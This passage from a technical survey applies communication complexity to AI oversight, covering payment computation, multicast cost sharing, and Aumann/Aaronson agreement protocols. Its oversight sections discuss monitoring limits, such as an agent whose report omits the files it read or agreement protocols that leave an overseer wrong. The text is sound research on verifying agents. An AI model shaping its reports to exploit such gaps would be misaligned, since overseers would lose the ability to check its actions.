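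If the protocol always finds the best allocation, making participants honest usually takes little extra communication. Each participant reports what the final allocation is worth to it, and the designer pays each one the sum of the others' reports. Each participant's payoff then equals the total value, so nobody gains by reducing it. Nisan and Segal point out that this is expensive. For the three time slots, teams 2, 3 and 4 would each receive 3, so the designer would pay 9 to allocate slots worth 3.

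Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues, in *Informational Overhead of Incentive Compatibility*, found the first large gap, for a rule that doesn't maximise total value. Each of n players, arranged in a circle, holds a k-bit number between 0 and 1. If every number is at least ½, everyone wins. If exactly one player's number is below ½, only that player can win, and it wins if its number is at least the next player's number minus ½. In all other cases, everyone loses. Finding the outcome takes at most n + k + 1 bits, because each player reports whether its number is at least ½, and then at most one player has to send its whole number.

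If losers pay nothing, a winner must pay the smallest number with which it would still have won. When everyone wins, this is the next player's number minus ½, so every number can be worked out from the payments. Determining the payments therefore takes at least n(k − 1) bits for n players with k-bit numbers. With ten players and 1,000-bit numbers, 1,011 bits are enough to determine the outcome, but determining the payments takes at least 9,990. The journal version, *The communication burden of payment determination* (2013), also assumes that losers pay nothing.

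Dobzinski and Ron (2021), in *The Communication Complexity of Payment Computation*, gave two constructions showing that the gap can be exponential. The first relies on the number of possible payments. Alice holds a number r, and she values each of the 2^k + 1 outcomes at r times a publicly known weight. Bob doesn't care which outcome occurs, but his private information sets the thresholds of r at which the outcome moves up to the next one. To find the outcome, Alice sends r rounded down, in k + 1 bits, and Bob announces the outcome in another k + 1.

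Alice's payment depends on all the thresholds below r. At each threshold she must be indifferent between the lower outcome and the higher one, or she would misreport a number near it. Each step up must therefore raise her payment by the threshold times the increase in weight. A small version has three outcomes with weights 0, 1 and 10, and lets r run from 0 to 3. Suppose r is 3, so that the outcome is always the third one:

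| Bob's thresholds for the second and third outcomes | Alice's payment |
|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 2 × 1 + 3 × 9 = 29 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 × 1 + 3 × 9 = 28 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 × 1 + 2 × 9 = 19 |

In the full construction, the weights grow so quickly that no two sets of thresholds give the same payment. When k is at least 2, there are more than 2^(2^k) sets, so writing down the payment takes at least 2^k bits. Dobzinski and Ron prove that any payments that make Alice honest need at least 2^(k−1) bits, even if the scheme can also charge her a fixed amount. With k = 20, the parties can find the outcome with 42 bits, but the payments take at least 524,288.

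Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues independently found a similar two-person gap in *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness* (2020). Bob holds a string of n bits, and finding the outcome takes on the order of log n bits of communication. To keep Alice honest, her payments for outcomes i and i + 1 must differ by almost exactly 2^i if Bob's i-th bit is 1, and by almost nothing if it is 0. The difference between her payments for the first and last outcomes therefore encodes Bob's whole string.

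With two participants, a gap this large always comes from the number of possible payments, because once both know the outcome, each can work out what the other owes and tell them the amount. Dobzinski and Ron's second construction adds a third participant and needs far fewer possible payments. Bob and Charlie each hold a string of k bits, and Alice holds a number r from 0 to k − 1. The outcome is r rounded down, plus 1 if Bob and Charlie both have a 1 at that position. Its value to Alice is r times the outcome. To compute the outcome, Alice names the position, and Bob and Charlie each reveal their bit there.

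Alice's payment depends on what would have happened if she had reported each smaller number. Every earlier position where Bob and Charlie both have a 1 lowers the payment by 1, so anyone who knows the payment can tell whether they share any such position. Determining this is the set disjointness problem, which is also the problem of checking whether an agent touched anything forbidden. With a million positions, determining the outcome takes 22 bits of communication because it depends on only one position. The payment can be written in about 40 bits, but finding it takes on the order of a million because it depends on all the positions Alice might have named instead.

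Neither of these artificial rules maximises total value, so Dobzinski and Ron turn their first construction into an auction of 2^k identical items that does. They choose Bob's valuations so that Alice's VCG payments match her payments in the first construction. Finding the best allocation still takes on the order of k bits of communication, while computing the payments takes exponentially many. Alice's marginal contribution is her value minus her payment, so computing it also takes exponentially many bits in the hard cases.

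This doesn't contradict the low-communication scheme in which participants report what the final allocation is worth to them. In this auction, a single value can have exponentially many digits, so even one report can be very long. Lahaie and Parkes count real numbers instead of digits, so they would count that report as one number.

An overseer who can't rely on the other participants to follow the protocol may have to communicate much more. Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrak (2022), in *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design*, give the example of an auction in which bidders speak in turn and the winner pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the second bidder plans to bid 9 if the first bids 10, and 0 otherwise. A first bidder with a true value of 10 then does better by bidding 11, paying 0 instead of 9. For m identical units, each worth no more to a bidder than the one before, finding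 the best allocation and VCG payments takes a number of bits that grows as a power of log m. If honesty must be best whatever the others do, even two bidders need on the order of m log m bits.

### Cheaper payments

Dobzinski and Ron also show that payments take much less communication to find if they only have to be right on average. In the small version of their first construction, with r = 3 and thresholds of 1 and 2, the exact payment is 19. To find a payment that is right on average, another participant picks a random number z between 0 and 3, and the others rerun the protocol as if Alice held z. They charge her 3 times the weight of her actual outcome, minus 3 times the weight of the outcome for z. She pays 30 if z is below 1, 27 if it is between 1 and 2, and 0 if it is above 2, for an average of 19.

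Each participant's payment takes one extra run of the protocol, so finding the outcome and all n payments takes at most n + 1 times as many bits as finding the outcome alone. For two participants and k = 20, that is 126 bits instead of at least 524,288. The method works whenever each participant's private information is a single non-negative number from a finite set or from an interval starting at 0. It also works whenever the possible valuations form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two possible valuations is also possible.

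Alice has a reason to be honest only if she cares about the average payment and not the risk. The method is also less useful to an overseer who wants to know what happened in one case, since a charge of 0 or 30 is a poor estimate of 19. Averaging many draws would help in this small example, but in the full construction the weights differ so much that a few rare draws could dominate the average.

Exact payments also require fairly little communication when each participant either wins or loses and its private information is what winning is worth to it. A winner pays the lowest value with which it would still have won, apart from a fixed amount. The participants can find this threshold by binary search, rerunning the protocol at each step. If finding the outcome takes c bits, there are at most 2^c different thresholds, so the search takes on the order of c steps of about c bits each. For n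 participants, the total is on the order of n × c² bits. With two participants and an outcome that takes 42 bits, that is about 3,500 bits, up to a constant factor.

When a rule has more outcomes but each participant still has one private number, Dobzinski and Ron's bound grows in proportion to the number of outcomes, which is why their exponential gaps need so many outcomes. Some common settings require even less extra communication. Babaioff and colleagues show that finding the winner and the payment in a single-item auction takes at most three times as many bits as finding the winner alone. A similar limit applies to deciding whether to build a bridge, given what it is worth to each user, when the users' values are enough bits long.

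### When a payment measures contribution

Even under VCG, a team's payment measures what the other teams lost, not what the team contributed. Team 1, for example, paid 2 and contributed 1. An overseer who sees only the payment still needs to know what the slots were worth to team 1. The payment can also depend on how the mechanism breaks ties. If two bidders both value an item at 10, the winner pays 10 and the other pays nothing, although each has a marginal contribution of 0. *Iterative Vickrey Auctions via Linear Programming* (2025) notes that the payoff is the same whichever best allocation the auction chooses.

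VCG pays a supplier its cost plus its marginal contribution, as *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* (2025) shows for sellers of training data. The payment is at most the value buyers would lose if that seller's data disappeared and their other purchases stayed the same. This upper limit is the but-for comparison with everything else held fixed, which gave 3 for team 1.

Other payments can make people honest without measuring contribution. Adding an amount that doesn't depend on a participant's own report changes its payoff but not its incentives. When the designer pays each team the sum of the others' values, all four teams end up with 3, including the three that contributed nothing. Babaioff and colleagues give a case in which no payment is necessary. One bidder always values an item at 10 and the other values it at 0 or 1. The first bidder always wins, so neither has a reason to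 lie if the item is free. But the first bidder's contribution is 10 or 9, depending on the other's value, so measuring it takes one bit of communication from the other bidder.

Conversely, a payment can be hard to find even when the contribution is easy to compute. In Dobzinski and Ron's three-person construction, Bob and Charlie are indifferent between outcomes, so Alice never makes them worse off. The highest outcome, k, is always best for the group, so her marginal contribution to the best total is k times r, which she can compute without hearing from anyone. Communication is necessary only because the rule often chooses some other outcome, and she needs an incentive to be honest under that rule.

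Marginal contributions also don't always add up to the total value. The four teams' contributions are 1, 0, 0 and 0, which is a third of the value, and team 1 pays the other 2 to the computer's owner. In an example from *Fair Combinatorial Auctions*, the contributions account for all of the value. The best allocation gives item a to buyer 2 and item b to buyer 3, for a total of 4, while buyer 1 alone could get a value of 2 from the items. Removing buyer 2 or buyer 3 lowers the best total to 2, so each contributes 2. They keep the whole value of 4, and the seller receives nothing, although buyer 1 would have paid up to 2.

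## Dividing a network's cost by two measures of contribution

The marginal contributions of the four teams added up to less than the total value because the teams competed for the same slots. When participants share a cost, their marginal contributions can add up to more than the total, and charges based on them may not cover the cost. Charges based on another measure always add up to the full cost, but establishing them can take far more communication.

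In *Sharing the Cost of Multicast Transmissions* (2001), Feigenbaum, Papadimitriou and Shenker compared the two measures in a network that sends a film to many users. The source sends one copy down a tree of links, and the network duplicates it wherever the tree branches. Each user sits at a node and has a private value for the film. Each link has a cost, available only to the nodes at its two ends. The nodes must compute which users get the film and what each user pays. The nodes follow the protocol, but users may lie about their values if lying benefits them.

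The welfare of a group of users is the sum of their values minus the cost of the links needed to reach them. The following tree has four links and one user at each node below the source:

| Node | Receives from | Cost of that link | User's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | source | 12 | 10 |
| B | A | 2 | 5 |
| C | A | 2 | 7 |
| D | C | 3 | 6 |

Serving all four users costs 19 and is worth 28 to them, so their welfare is 9.

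### One message up and one message down

The marginal-cost mechanism applies the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, so it serves the group of users that yields the highest total welfare and gives each user a net benefit equal to its marginal contribution to that welfare. Feigenbaum and colleagues compute the result in two passes through the tree.

In the upward pass, each node adds its users' values to any positive numbers it receives from the nodes below, then subtracts the cost of the link above it. It sends the result, which is the welfare of its whole branch, up that link. D sends 6 − 3 = 3, and C sends 7 + 3 − 2 = 8. B sends 5 − 2 = 3, and A sends 10 + 3 + 8 − 12 = 9. A negative result would mean that the branch is not worth serving. None of these results is negative, so everyone gets the film.

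In the downward pass, each node learns the lowest branch welfare on the path between itself and the source. A user whose value is no higher than this minimum pays nothing, because every branch on the path would still be worth serving without that user's value. A user with a higher value pays the difference between that value and the minimum, because without the user's value the network would cut off a branch whose welfare equals the minimum.

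| User | Value | Lowest branch welfare on the path | Marginal contribution | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 7 | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

For example, without A's value, the tree's welfare would be 3 + 8 − 12 = −1, so the network would serve nobody and welfare would fall from 9 to 0.

The four counterfactuals each remove one user, but the nodes never rerun the calculation, because one number summarises all the information needed about a branch. Each link carries two messages, however many users there are. No algorithm can use fewer, since a user's charge can depend on values both above and below that user in the tree.

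The method relies on a fixed tree. Feigenbaum and colleagues prove that if the network could choose among many possible trees, it would be NP-hard even to find one whose welfare is within a constant factor of the best. This difficulty is computational, so it would remain even if a single party held all the data.

### The Shapley value

The second measure is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Imagine that the users join one at a time, and record how much each one adds to the cost when it joins. A user's Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible orders of joining. For user i in a group R of r users, it is

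f_i(R) = Σ [ |S|! (r − |S| − 1)! / r! ] × [ c(S ∪ {i}) − c(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S of the other users, |S| is the number of users in S, and c(S) is the cost of reaching them. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the users in S join before i.

On a tree, the formula splits each link's cost equally among the users who need it. This is because the first of them adds the link's full cost, later ones add nothing, and each is equally likely to come first. The shares always add up to the total cost, unlike degrees of responsibility, which add up to 11/6 in the 11–0 election.

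The nodes can also compute the shares for a fixed group in two passes. They first count the users below each link and send the counts up. Each node then divides the cost of the link above it by the count and adds the share passed down from above. With all four users, A's share is 12/4 = 3 and B's is 3 + 2 = 5. C's is 3 + 2/2 = 4, and D's is 4 + 3 = 7. An overseer dividing a bill among people who have already watched the film needs only these two passes, which use as few messages as the marginal-cost mechanism.

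If the users can still decline the film, D will not pay 7 for something worth 6. D leaves, and the others have to split the shared links among fewer people. The Shapley value mechanism repeats the calculation until everyone left is willing to pay:

| Round | A's share | B's share | C's share | D's share | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 7 | D, with a value of 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | – | B, with a value of 5 |
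| 3 | 6 | – | 8 | – | C, with a value of 7 |
| 4 | 12 | – | – | – | A, with a value of 10 |

Nobody gets the film, although serving everyone would have been worth 9 more than it cost. Each departure caused the next, and the nodes needed one round per user. In a network with 1,000 links and 1,000 users, the marginal-cost mechanism uses 2,000 messages, while this method can use up to about two million.

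### Why the rounds are hard to combine

A cleverer algorithm might send enough information in the first round to make the later ones unnecessary. A path with two links shows the difficulty. Let c₁ be the cost of the link from the source to the first node and c₂ the cost of the link from the first node to the second. One user at the first node will stay at any price, and two users at the second node may leave. If both stay, each pays c₁/3 + c₂/2. If one leaves, the other pays c₁/2 + c₂. These two shares are 3 and 5 when the links cost 6 and 2, and 3 and 5.5 when they cost 3 and 4. A remaining user with a value of 5.2 would stay in the first case and leave in the second, but the second node can't distinguish the cases if it receives only the first share.

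Feigenbaum and colleagues extend this to a path of n links, with n users at the far end who leave one by one. Each round compares one private value at the far end with a weighted sum of the link costs, and the weights change from round to round. The n sums are independent, meaning none can be computed from the others by adding and scaling. A node that has received m numbers can make at most m independent comparisons with the other side's data, so all n comparisons need at least n messages over the last link. By a similar argument, a number of links proportional to n must each carry a number of messages proportional to n, so the total is on the order of n².

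This theorem covers linear distributed algorithms, in which every message is a weighted sum of the sender's own numbers and the messages it has received, and nodes make decisions by comparing such sums. The algorithms above for both mechanisms are linear. The restriction prevents algorithms from packing many numbers into one, but also from multiplying two private numbers. Feigenbaum and colleagues expected the bound to hold with nonlinear algebra but did not prove it. They also left open whether the bound holds when every node knows all the link costs in advance.

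In 2002, Feigenbaum, Krishnamurthy, Sami and Shenker proved a bound that counts bits, in *Hardness results for multicast cost sharing*. Bläser (2004), in *Approximate Budget Balanced Mechanisms with Low Communication Costs*, reports that it applies to every mechanism that meets the following conditions:

- The charges exactly cover the cost.
- No group of users can lie in a way that helps some of them and harms none of them.
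- Users joined by a path of zero cost receive equal treatment.
- No user receives money or pays more than its stated value, and a high enough bid always gets the film.

With p users and n nodes, any such mechanism must, in the worst case, send on the order of p bits per link over on the order of n links. This bound applies to nonlinear algorithms as well as linear ones, and to other mechanisms as well as the Shapley mechanism. Changing the formula for the shares therefore doesn't avoid the communication if the mechanism still meets the four conditions.

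The two mechanisms are also easier to compare in bits. Suppose a million users each have a whole-number value below 1,024, and the link costs are whole numbers too. The welfare of a branch is then below 2^30, so the marginal-cost mechanism needs about 60 bits per link for its two messages. Under the 2002 bound, the other mechanism needs on the order of a million bits over many of the links.

### What the cheaper measure gives up

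The marginal-cost charges in the example add up to 6 and the links cost 19, leaving a deficit of 13. This equals the users' total marginal contributions, 22, minus the welfare of 9. The deficit always equals this difference, because the charges equal the served users' total value minus their marginal contributions, and the cost equals the same total value minus the welfare.

Moulin and Shenker studied this shortfall in *Strategyproof Sharing of Submodular Access Costs* (1996). They found that the marginal-cost mechanism never collects more than the cost and may collect nothing. Suppose two users sit at one node, each values the film at 10, and the link to them costs 10. Either user alone would justify the link, so neither one's presence affects whether the other gets the film, and both watch it free.

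Users can also exploit this by lying together. If each really values the film at 1, the network should not serve them. But if both claim a value of 10, they get it free, and the network spends 10 to provide a benefit of 2. If only one of them lied, that user would get the film but pay 9. In *Approximation and collusion in multicast cost sharing*, Archer, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2004) worked out exactly which groups can cheat the mechanism this way.

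Raising the charges to close the gap would give users a reason to lie. Green, Kohlberg and Laffont showed in 1976 that no mechanism that makes honesty each user's best strategy can always both maximise welfare and exactly cover the cost. Among such mechanisms that also never pay users and never charge them more than their stated values, the marginal-cost mechanism is essentially the only one that maximises welfare.

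The Shapley mechanism covers the cost exactly but can lose welfare. Moulin and Shenker proved that its worst-case welfare loss is the smallest of any mechanism that exactly covers the cost, resists group lying and meets the same basic conditions. The loss can still be large, and in the example it was the entire 9. Moulin and Shenker also compared the Shapley mechanism's worst-case welfare loss with the other mechanism's largest possible shortfall, and found that neither is always bigger.

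In 1996, Moulin and Shenker concluded that covering the cost was better, mainly because it allows protection against users lying as a group and gives the designer more freedom in dividing the bill. Five years later, Shenker and his co-authors concluded that only the marginal-cost mechanism was practical for large numbers of users. The economic argument from 1996 still holds, but it did not count messages. It may well be the better guide for a small network, where a few thousand extra messages hardly matter. On a large network, using the marginal-cost mechanism requires someone willing to pay its deficit.

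### Covering the cost approximately

An overseer who can accept charges that only roughly cover the cost has a third option, a mechanism found by Archer and colleagues. It resists lying by groups and, in the worst case, needs exponentially less communication than the Shapley mechanism. According to Bläser, if the designer chooses a number κ greater than 1, the mechanism sends about log p / log κ numbers over each link, and the total charge is within a factor of κ^h of the cost, where h is the height of the tree.

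With a million users, a tree of height 10 and κ = 1.01, each link carries about 1,400 numbers, whereas the exact method could send up to two million over a single link. The charges come within about 11% of the cost, but errors accumulate down the tree. On a path of 1,000 links, the same κ guarantees only that the charges are within a factor of about 21,000 of the cost.

For tall trees, Bläser runs the mechanism on an imaginary tree whose height grows only as log n, while the real nodes carry its messages. The number of messages per link then grows slightly faster than (log n)³. One real link's cost can be included in the costs of several imaginary links, up to the order of log n of them. Users may therefore pay for it several times, and the total charge can exceed the cost by a factor on the order of log n. Scaling all the charges down guarantees a total within a factor on the order of √(log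 n) of the cost, but that total may be too low.

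## Agreeing on an estimate instead of settling a fact

An overseer may want to estimate something, such as the damage an agent's work will probably cause, and may be satisfied if the agent's estimate is close to the overseer's own. Agreeing in this way can take far less communication than computing the answer, even to within a small error, because two estimates can be close to each other while both are far from the truth.

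### Aumann's theorem

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two honest people who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule from a common prior must have the same estimate if each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on. A common prior means that they assigned the same probabilities to everything before either learned anything private. The result holds even if neither has any idea what evidence the other has.

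People can reach that point by announcing their estimates in turn, as in the example of the valve and the reservoir. Suppose both parties consider all 16 combinations of setting and level equally likely. An agent that set the valve to 2 estimates a 50% chance of an overflow, and an overseer who read a level of 1 estimates 25%. The agent announces 50%. Each setting gives a different estimate, so the overseer learns that the valve was at 2, works out that there was no overflow, and announces 0%. The agent infers that the level was 0 or 1 and also moves to 0%. They now agree, although the agent never learns the exact level.

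In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson imagines that Bob gives a 5% chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050, while Alice gives 90%. If they meet the theorem's conditions, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average once he has heard hers. Real arguments rarely go this way. Aaronson at first suspected that the theorem fails in practice because the conversation would take too long, but he proved that the conversation need not be long.

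### A limit on the length of the conversation

In Aaronson's setting, the parties estimate a quantity f between 0 and 1. They (ε,δ)-agree when the probability that their estimates differ by more than ε is at most δ under their common prior. If they take turns announcing their current estimates, they agree in this sense after at most 1/(δε²) messages. This limit doesn't depend on the size of each party's private record. When ε and δ are both 0.1, it is 1,000 messages.

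The proof tracks the average square of the estimates over all the states the prior allows. When the agent announces an estimate, the overseer combines it with private evidence to form a new one, which may be higher or lower but equals the announced estimate on average over the states consistent with the announcement. Spreading numbers out around a fixed average raises their average square, here by exactly the average squared gap between the new estimate and the announced one. If the two still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the increase is more than δε². The overseer's reply has the same effect on the agent's estimates. The average square can't exceed 1, because no estimate does, so such increases can continue for at most 1/(δε²) messages.

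In the valve example, the agent's first estimate is 0, ¼, ½ or ¾, depending on the setting, and the average squared estimate is about 0.22. After the announcement, the overseer knows the outcome, so its estimate is 1 in the six overflow cells and 0 in the other ten. The average squared estimate is now 0.375.

Two bits per message are enough, even though an estimate is a real number that could take many bits to send. Both parties keep track of what an outsider who shares their prior and hears every message would estimate. The sender then reports only whether its own estimate is well above the outsider's, well below it, or close to it. The number of messages is still on the order of 1/(δε²), but the constant in Aaronson's proof is 3,072, which Aaronson did not try to reduce. With ε and δ at 0.1, the proof guarantees agreement within about six million bits. That is far fewer bits than a gigabyte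 file contains, but more than the agent would need to send a million-bit action log in full.

The parties may need much less communication than this. The best lower bound Aaronson found is on the order of log(1/ε) bits from each party. Suppose each party holds a random number between 0 and ½, and f is the total. Each party's estimate is its own number plus its best guess at the other's, so the estimates can't be close until each has a good idea of the other's number. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.1, each must send at least eight bits.

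These results depend on the prior, because δ is a probability under the parties' shared beliefs. If those beliefs are badly wrong, the true state may be one where the parties keep disagreeing. Aaronson conjectured that, for some functions of two n-bit records, agreement in every possible state requires a number of bits proportional to n.

### Agreeing on a poor estimate

Suppose the overseer wants to know whether the sum of the valve setting and the level is odd. Each party knows one of the two numbers and, whatever its value, considers an odd sum and an even sum equally likely. Both announce 50%, so they agree, but neither learns anything. The agent could have settled the question by telling the overseer whether its setting was odd, which takes one bit.

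The same thing happens on a larger scale with random functions. Aaronson notes that if f is a random function of two n-bit records, the parties need on the order of n bits to find its value to within 0.1 with high probability. Suppose n is 20 and each cell of the table contains an independent random number between 0 and 1. Each party's first estimate is the average of about a million cells, so both estimates are within a fraction of a percent of 0.5. The parties agree before they exchange any messages, although the true value is more than 0.1 away from 0.5 in 80% of cells.

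Sometimes the parties agree sooner if they send less information. Aaronson constructs a quantity from two strings of random signs, in which each sign becomes informative only after the other party has revealed the one before it. Each announcement settles one disagreement and creates the next. For ε = 0.001 and δ = ½, each string has about 960 signs, and the standard conversation needs on the order of 1,900 messages. Aaronson's alternative uses two messages of about a dozen bits each. The parties reveal only the first few signs and add more random noise to each successive one, so the conversation can end without a sharp disagreement.

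The two parties then agree to within 0.001, but their estimates are usually much further than that from the truth, because the signs they never revealed typically move the true value by nearly 0.09. The protocol works as intended, since Aaronson's definition requires only that the parties agree with each other, but it would be useless to an overseer who wants to know what the agent caused.

### Many agents and many objectives

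Aaronson assumes that the two parties share a prior, an assumption critics of Aumann's theorem often reject. He defends it by citing Cowen and Hanson's argument that two people with different priors had the same prior before whatever first made them differ, such as having different teachers. A person and a computer program may have no such shared starting point.

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) drops the assumption that agents share a prior. N agents, some human and some artificial, must agree on M objectives, such as how harmless or honest a given action is. With high probability, every pair of agents must end up with estimates within ε of each other on every objective. Nayebi states that for some objectives and priors, any protocol must use on the order of M × N² × log(1/ε) bits, and concludes that aligning AI systems with all human values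 is intractable, so people should choose a small set of objectives.

The first version, Nayebi (2025), derives this from Aaronson's example of adding private numbers. Each agent holds one number, and each objective is a total of these numbers. The proof takes two agents at a time and treats everyone else's number as known. This reduces the problem to Aaronson's two-person problem, which requires communication of order log(1/ε). The proof then multiplies that amount by the number of pairs, about N²/2, and by the number of objectives. Everyone has the same uniform prior in this example, so the bound doesn't depend on differences between priors.

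Bits sent for one pair of agents can also be useful to another, which multiplying by the number of pairs ignores. Suppose 100 agents each hold a number between 0 and ½ and must reach estimates of the total that differ by at most 0.001. Each agent announces its number to everyone, rounded to the middle of one of 500 equal intervals, which takes nine bits. Each then adds its own exact number to the rounded numbers from the others, so any two estimates differ only by those two agents' rounding errors, which add up to at most 0.001. Even if every message is private, the agents can send their rounded numbers to one agent, which adds them up and sends back the total.

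| How 100 agents agree on one total to within 0.001 | Bits |
|---|---|
| 4,950 pairs counted separately, at 8 bits from each member | 79,200 |
| private messages through one agent | 2,475 |
| announcements that everyone hears | 900 |

This calculation, which is not in Nayebi's work, shows that the example can't support the factor N². Each agent still has to send at least eight bits if δ is 0.1, so the example supports a bound of order M × N × log(1/ε). Another example might require N², but proving that would take a different argument. In the published framework, agents broadcast their messages, and that is when counting pairs most overstates the communication needed. In a talk in June 2026, Nayebi still explained the factor as the number of pairs.

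The example also breaks the framework's rule that objectives lie between 0 and 1, since the total can reach 50. Dividing the total by 50 fixes this but reduces the effect of each agent's number, so the 100 estimates are within 0.01 of each other before anyone communicates.

The factor M is better justified, provided that each objective depends on separate data, as it does in Nayebi's framework. If 1,000 objectives all depend on the same log, the agent can send the log once, and anyone who knows the objectives can evaluate all of them. With 1,000 unrelated totals, the announcements take 900,000 bits, or about 113 kilobytes. Communication becomes unmanageable only if the number of objectives is enormous, as in Nayebi's main illustration, which has a separate objective for every possible state of the world.

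### What different priors add

For agents with different priors, Nayebi gives a method that always reaches agreement. They exchange messages until their beliefs are compatible with some common prior, and then follow Aaronson's protocol. The number of messages is on the order of

M N² D + M³ N⁷ / (ε²δ²),

where D is the number of possible states. Unlike Aaronson's bound, this one depends on how much there is to know, and does so very steeply. An agent and an overseer who each hold a 20-bit record have about a trillion joint states, so the first term alone is in the trillions. Yet they could exchange both records in 40 bits. If the two records determine the outcome, they would then agree whatever their priors were.

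The published version adds two stronger lower bounds for restricted protocols. One assumes that the agents' beliefs don't end up much further apart than they started, but it raises the general bound by at most a constant factor for any reasonable ε. The other increases with D and comes close to the upper bound. It applies when the agents first construct a common prior in a particular way, and when each bit they send changes the relative likelihood of any two states by at most a fixed factor. Nayebi considers this limit mild because people usually change their minds gradually. But it rules out statements such as "the valve was at 3", which an honest agent makes with probability 1 in some states and 0 in others. An overseer who can ask for the record can therefore avoid this bound.

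### The work of computing an estimate

To announce the right estimate, an agent must work out what the other party would have said in every state still possible. Agents with limited computing power can approximate this by sampling some of those states and simulating the conversation in each. Every simulated message requires further samples, so the work multiplies with each message.

Aaronson's version for two parties with a common prior takes time exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), but the time doesn't depend on the length of their records. The parties add a little noise to their messages so that small sampling errors rarely change what the other side infers. Without a common prior, Nayebi's bound on the running time is also exponential in D and in a power of N. Even when two agents share a prior and have only one objective, with very loose tolerances of ½, Nayebi's formula gives a number of steps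 with about 19 trillion digits.

These figures are upper limits on how long particular methods take, so they don't show that agreement must be this slow. Nayebi does prove a lower bound for methods based on sampling. If two priors differ only in the probability ν of a rare state, the agents need on the order of 1/ν samples before they can expect to see it. With ν as small as e^(−D), the time is exponential in D. Such a difference barely changes an average over all states, so it matters mainly to an overseer looking for a rare disaster, which is the case Nayebi has in mind.

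### Whether agreement leads to good decisions

An overseer often needs an estimate to make a decision, such as whether to shut the agent down. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) studies how well agreeing on an estimate supports such decisions. In its model, Alice and Bob each make a private observation and exchange messages. Someone then takes an action, and everyone receives the same reward, between −1 and 1. The communication complexity of such a game is the number of bits the best protocol needs to secure the best action.

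In some games of complexity c, Alice and Bob immediately agree on which action is best, yet earn an average reward of at most 2^(−c/2). When c is 20, that is about 0.001, even though a 20-bit conversation would have led them to the best action every time.

Continuing to talk after the first agreement can help, because the agreed action may change later. Bedaywi and colleagues call an agreement "lasting" if the action will never change again, and prove that lasting agreement guarantees an average reward of at least 2^(−c/2). This guarantee is weak unless c is small, and lasting agreement can be very slow to reach. In some games where a constant number of bits would be enough, it takes a number of rounds proportional to the number of possible observations. For 20-bit observations, that is on the order of a million rounds, even though either party could send its entire observation in 20 bits.

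Earlier researchers found conditions under which agreement produces good decisions. Several of these conditions require the parties' information to be substitutes, which roughly means that one party's evidence becomes less useful once the other's is known. The odd-or-even question is the opposite case, because neither number is useful without the other. Bedaywi and colleagues show that even the weakest of the main conditions implies that a short, useful protocol exists, so they look for such a protocol directly.

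Finding a good protocol is difficult even when one bit is enough. If Alice has 1,000 possible observations, there are 2^1000 ways to decide which of them she reports as 1. Bedaywi and colleagues first simplify the table by sorting its rows and columns into a limited number of groups, chosen so that the average reward of any action over any rectangle hardly changes. Any short protocol then performs about as well on the simplified table as on the full one, so Alice and Bob can just tell each other which groups their observations belong to.

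If c bits are enough to reach a given average reward, this method comes within δ of it using on the order of 4^c/δ² bits, or 2^c × m/δ² when the number of possible actions, m, is small. With two actions, a three-bit protocol and δ = 0.1, that is about 1,600 bits, up to a constant factor, however many rows the table has. Unless P = NP, any method that runs quickly and always finds the best action requires some exponential increase.

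"Quickly" here means that the running time is polynomial in the number of possible observations. A 30-bit record has about a billion possible values, and nobody could write down the table for a million-entry log. The method therefore suits an overseer who has already reduced the evidence to a manageable number of cases. For a long log, that would mean first deciding which features matter.

### Different understandings of the outcome

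So far, we have assumed that both parties know the same function f. But an agent and an overseer may define the outcome slightly differently. Suppose the agent counts an overflow when the valve setting and the level add up to at least 4, while the overseer also counts a total of 3, when the water reaches the brim. They disagree about four of the 16 cells. If the setting is 2 and the level is 1, an honest agent that hears the level will report "dry", and the overseer will record the wrong outcome.

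The overseer can avoid this by asking for the setting instead of a verdict and applying their own definition to it. Sending the whole record x works for any definition, as long as both parties agree on what the record contains. For example, if the overseer also cares about which files the agent read, an agent that lists only the files it changed has already applied its own definition. A complete access log would leave the choice of definition to the overseer.

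When the record is too long to send, a summary may work. *Communication with Contextual Uncertainty* (Ghazi, Komargodski and colleagues, 2015) studies an overseer who wants g(x,y) and an agent who knows only a similar function f. Neither knows the other's function, but f and g differ with probability at most δ over the likely inputs. The paper assumes that a single k-bit message from the agent would be enough if both knew g, and examines how much longer the message must be when each knows only their own function.

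If x and y are independent, the answer is only a constant factor longer for a fixed error. The parties use shared random bits to draw a list of levels the overseer might have seen. For each level, the agent reports the outcome its own definition gives for its actual record x. The overseer looks for a record that gives nearly the same outcomes under g and uses it in place of x. A k-bit protocol for g sorts the agent's possible records into at most 2^k groups with similar outcomes, so the overseer needs to test only one record from each group. A list of length proportional to k is enough to tell good candidates from bad ones.

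The constant factor can be large. If the overseer accepts an extra error of θ, the message has on the order of (k + log(1/θ))/θ² bits, and the total error is at most θ + 2δ plus the error of the original protocol. With k = 10, θ = 0.1 and definitions that differ 2% of the time (δ = 0.02), the agent sends on the order of 1,300 bits, and the overseer may be wrong up to 14% of the time, plus the original protocol's error. Sending this message is worthwhile only if the record is much longer than 1,300 bits. The errors may also fall mainly on borderline cases, which are often the ones the overseer most wants to examine.

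The method also needs both parties to have the same random bits. *The Power of Shared Randomness in Uncertain Communication* (2017) asks why parties who can't agree on the function should be expected to agree perfectly on the bits. For an overseer, agreeing on the bits is probably easier than agreeing on the function, since the overseer can publish a random string without knowing how the agent interprets anything.

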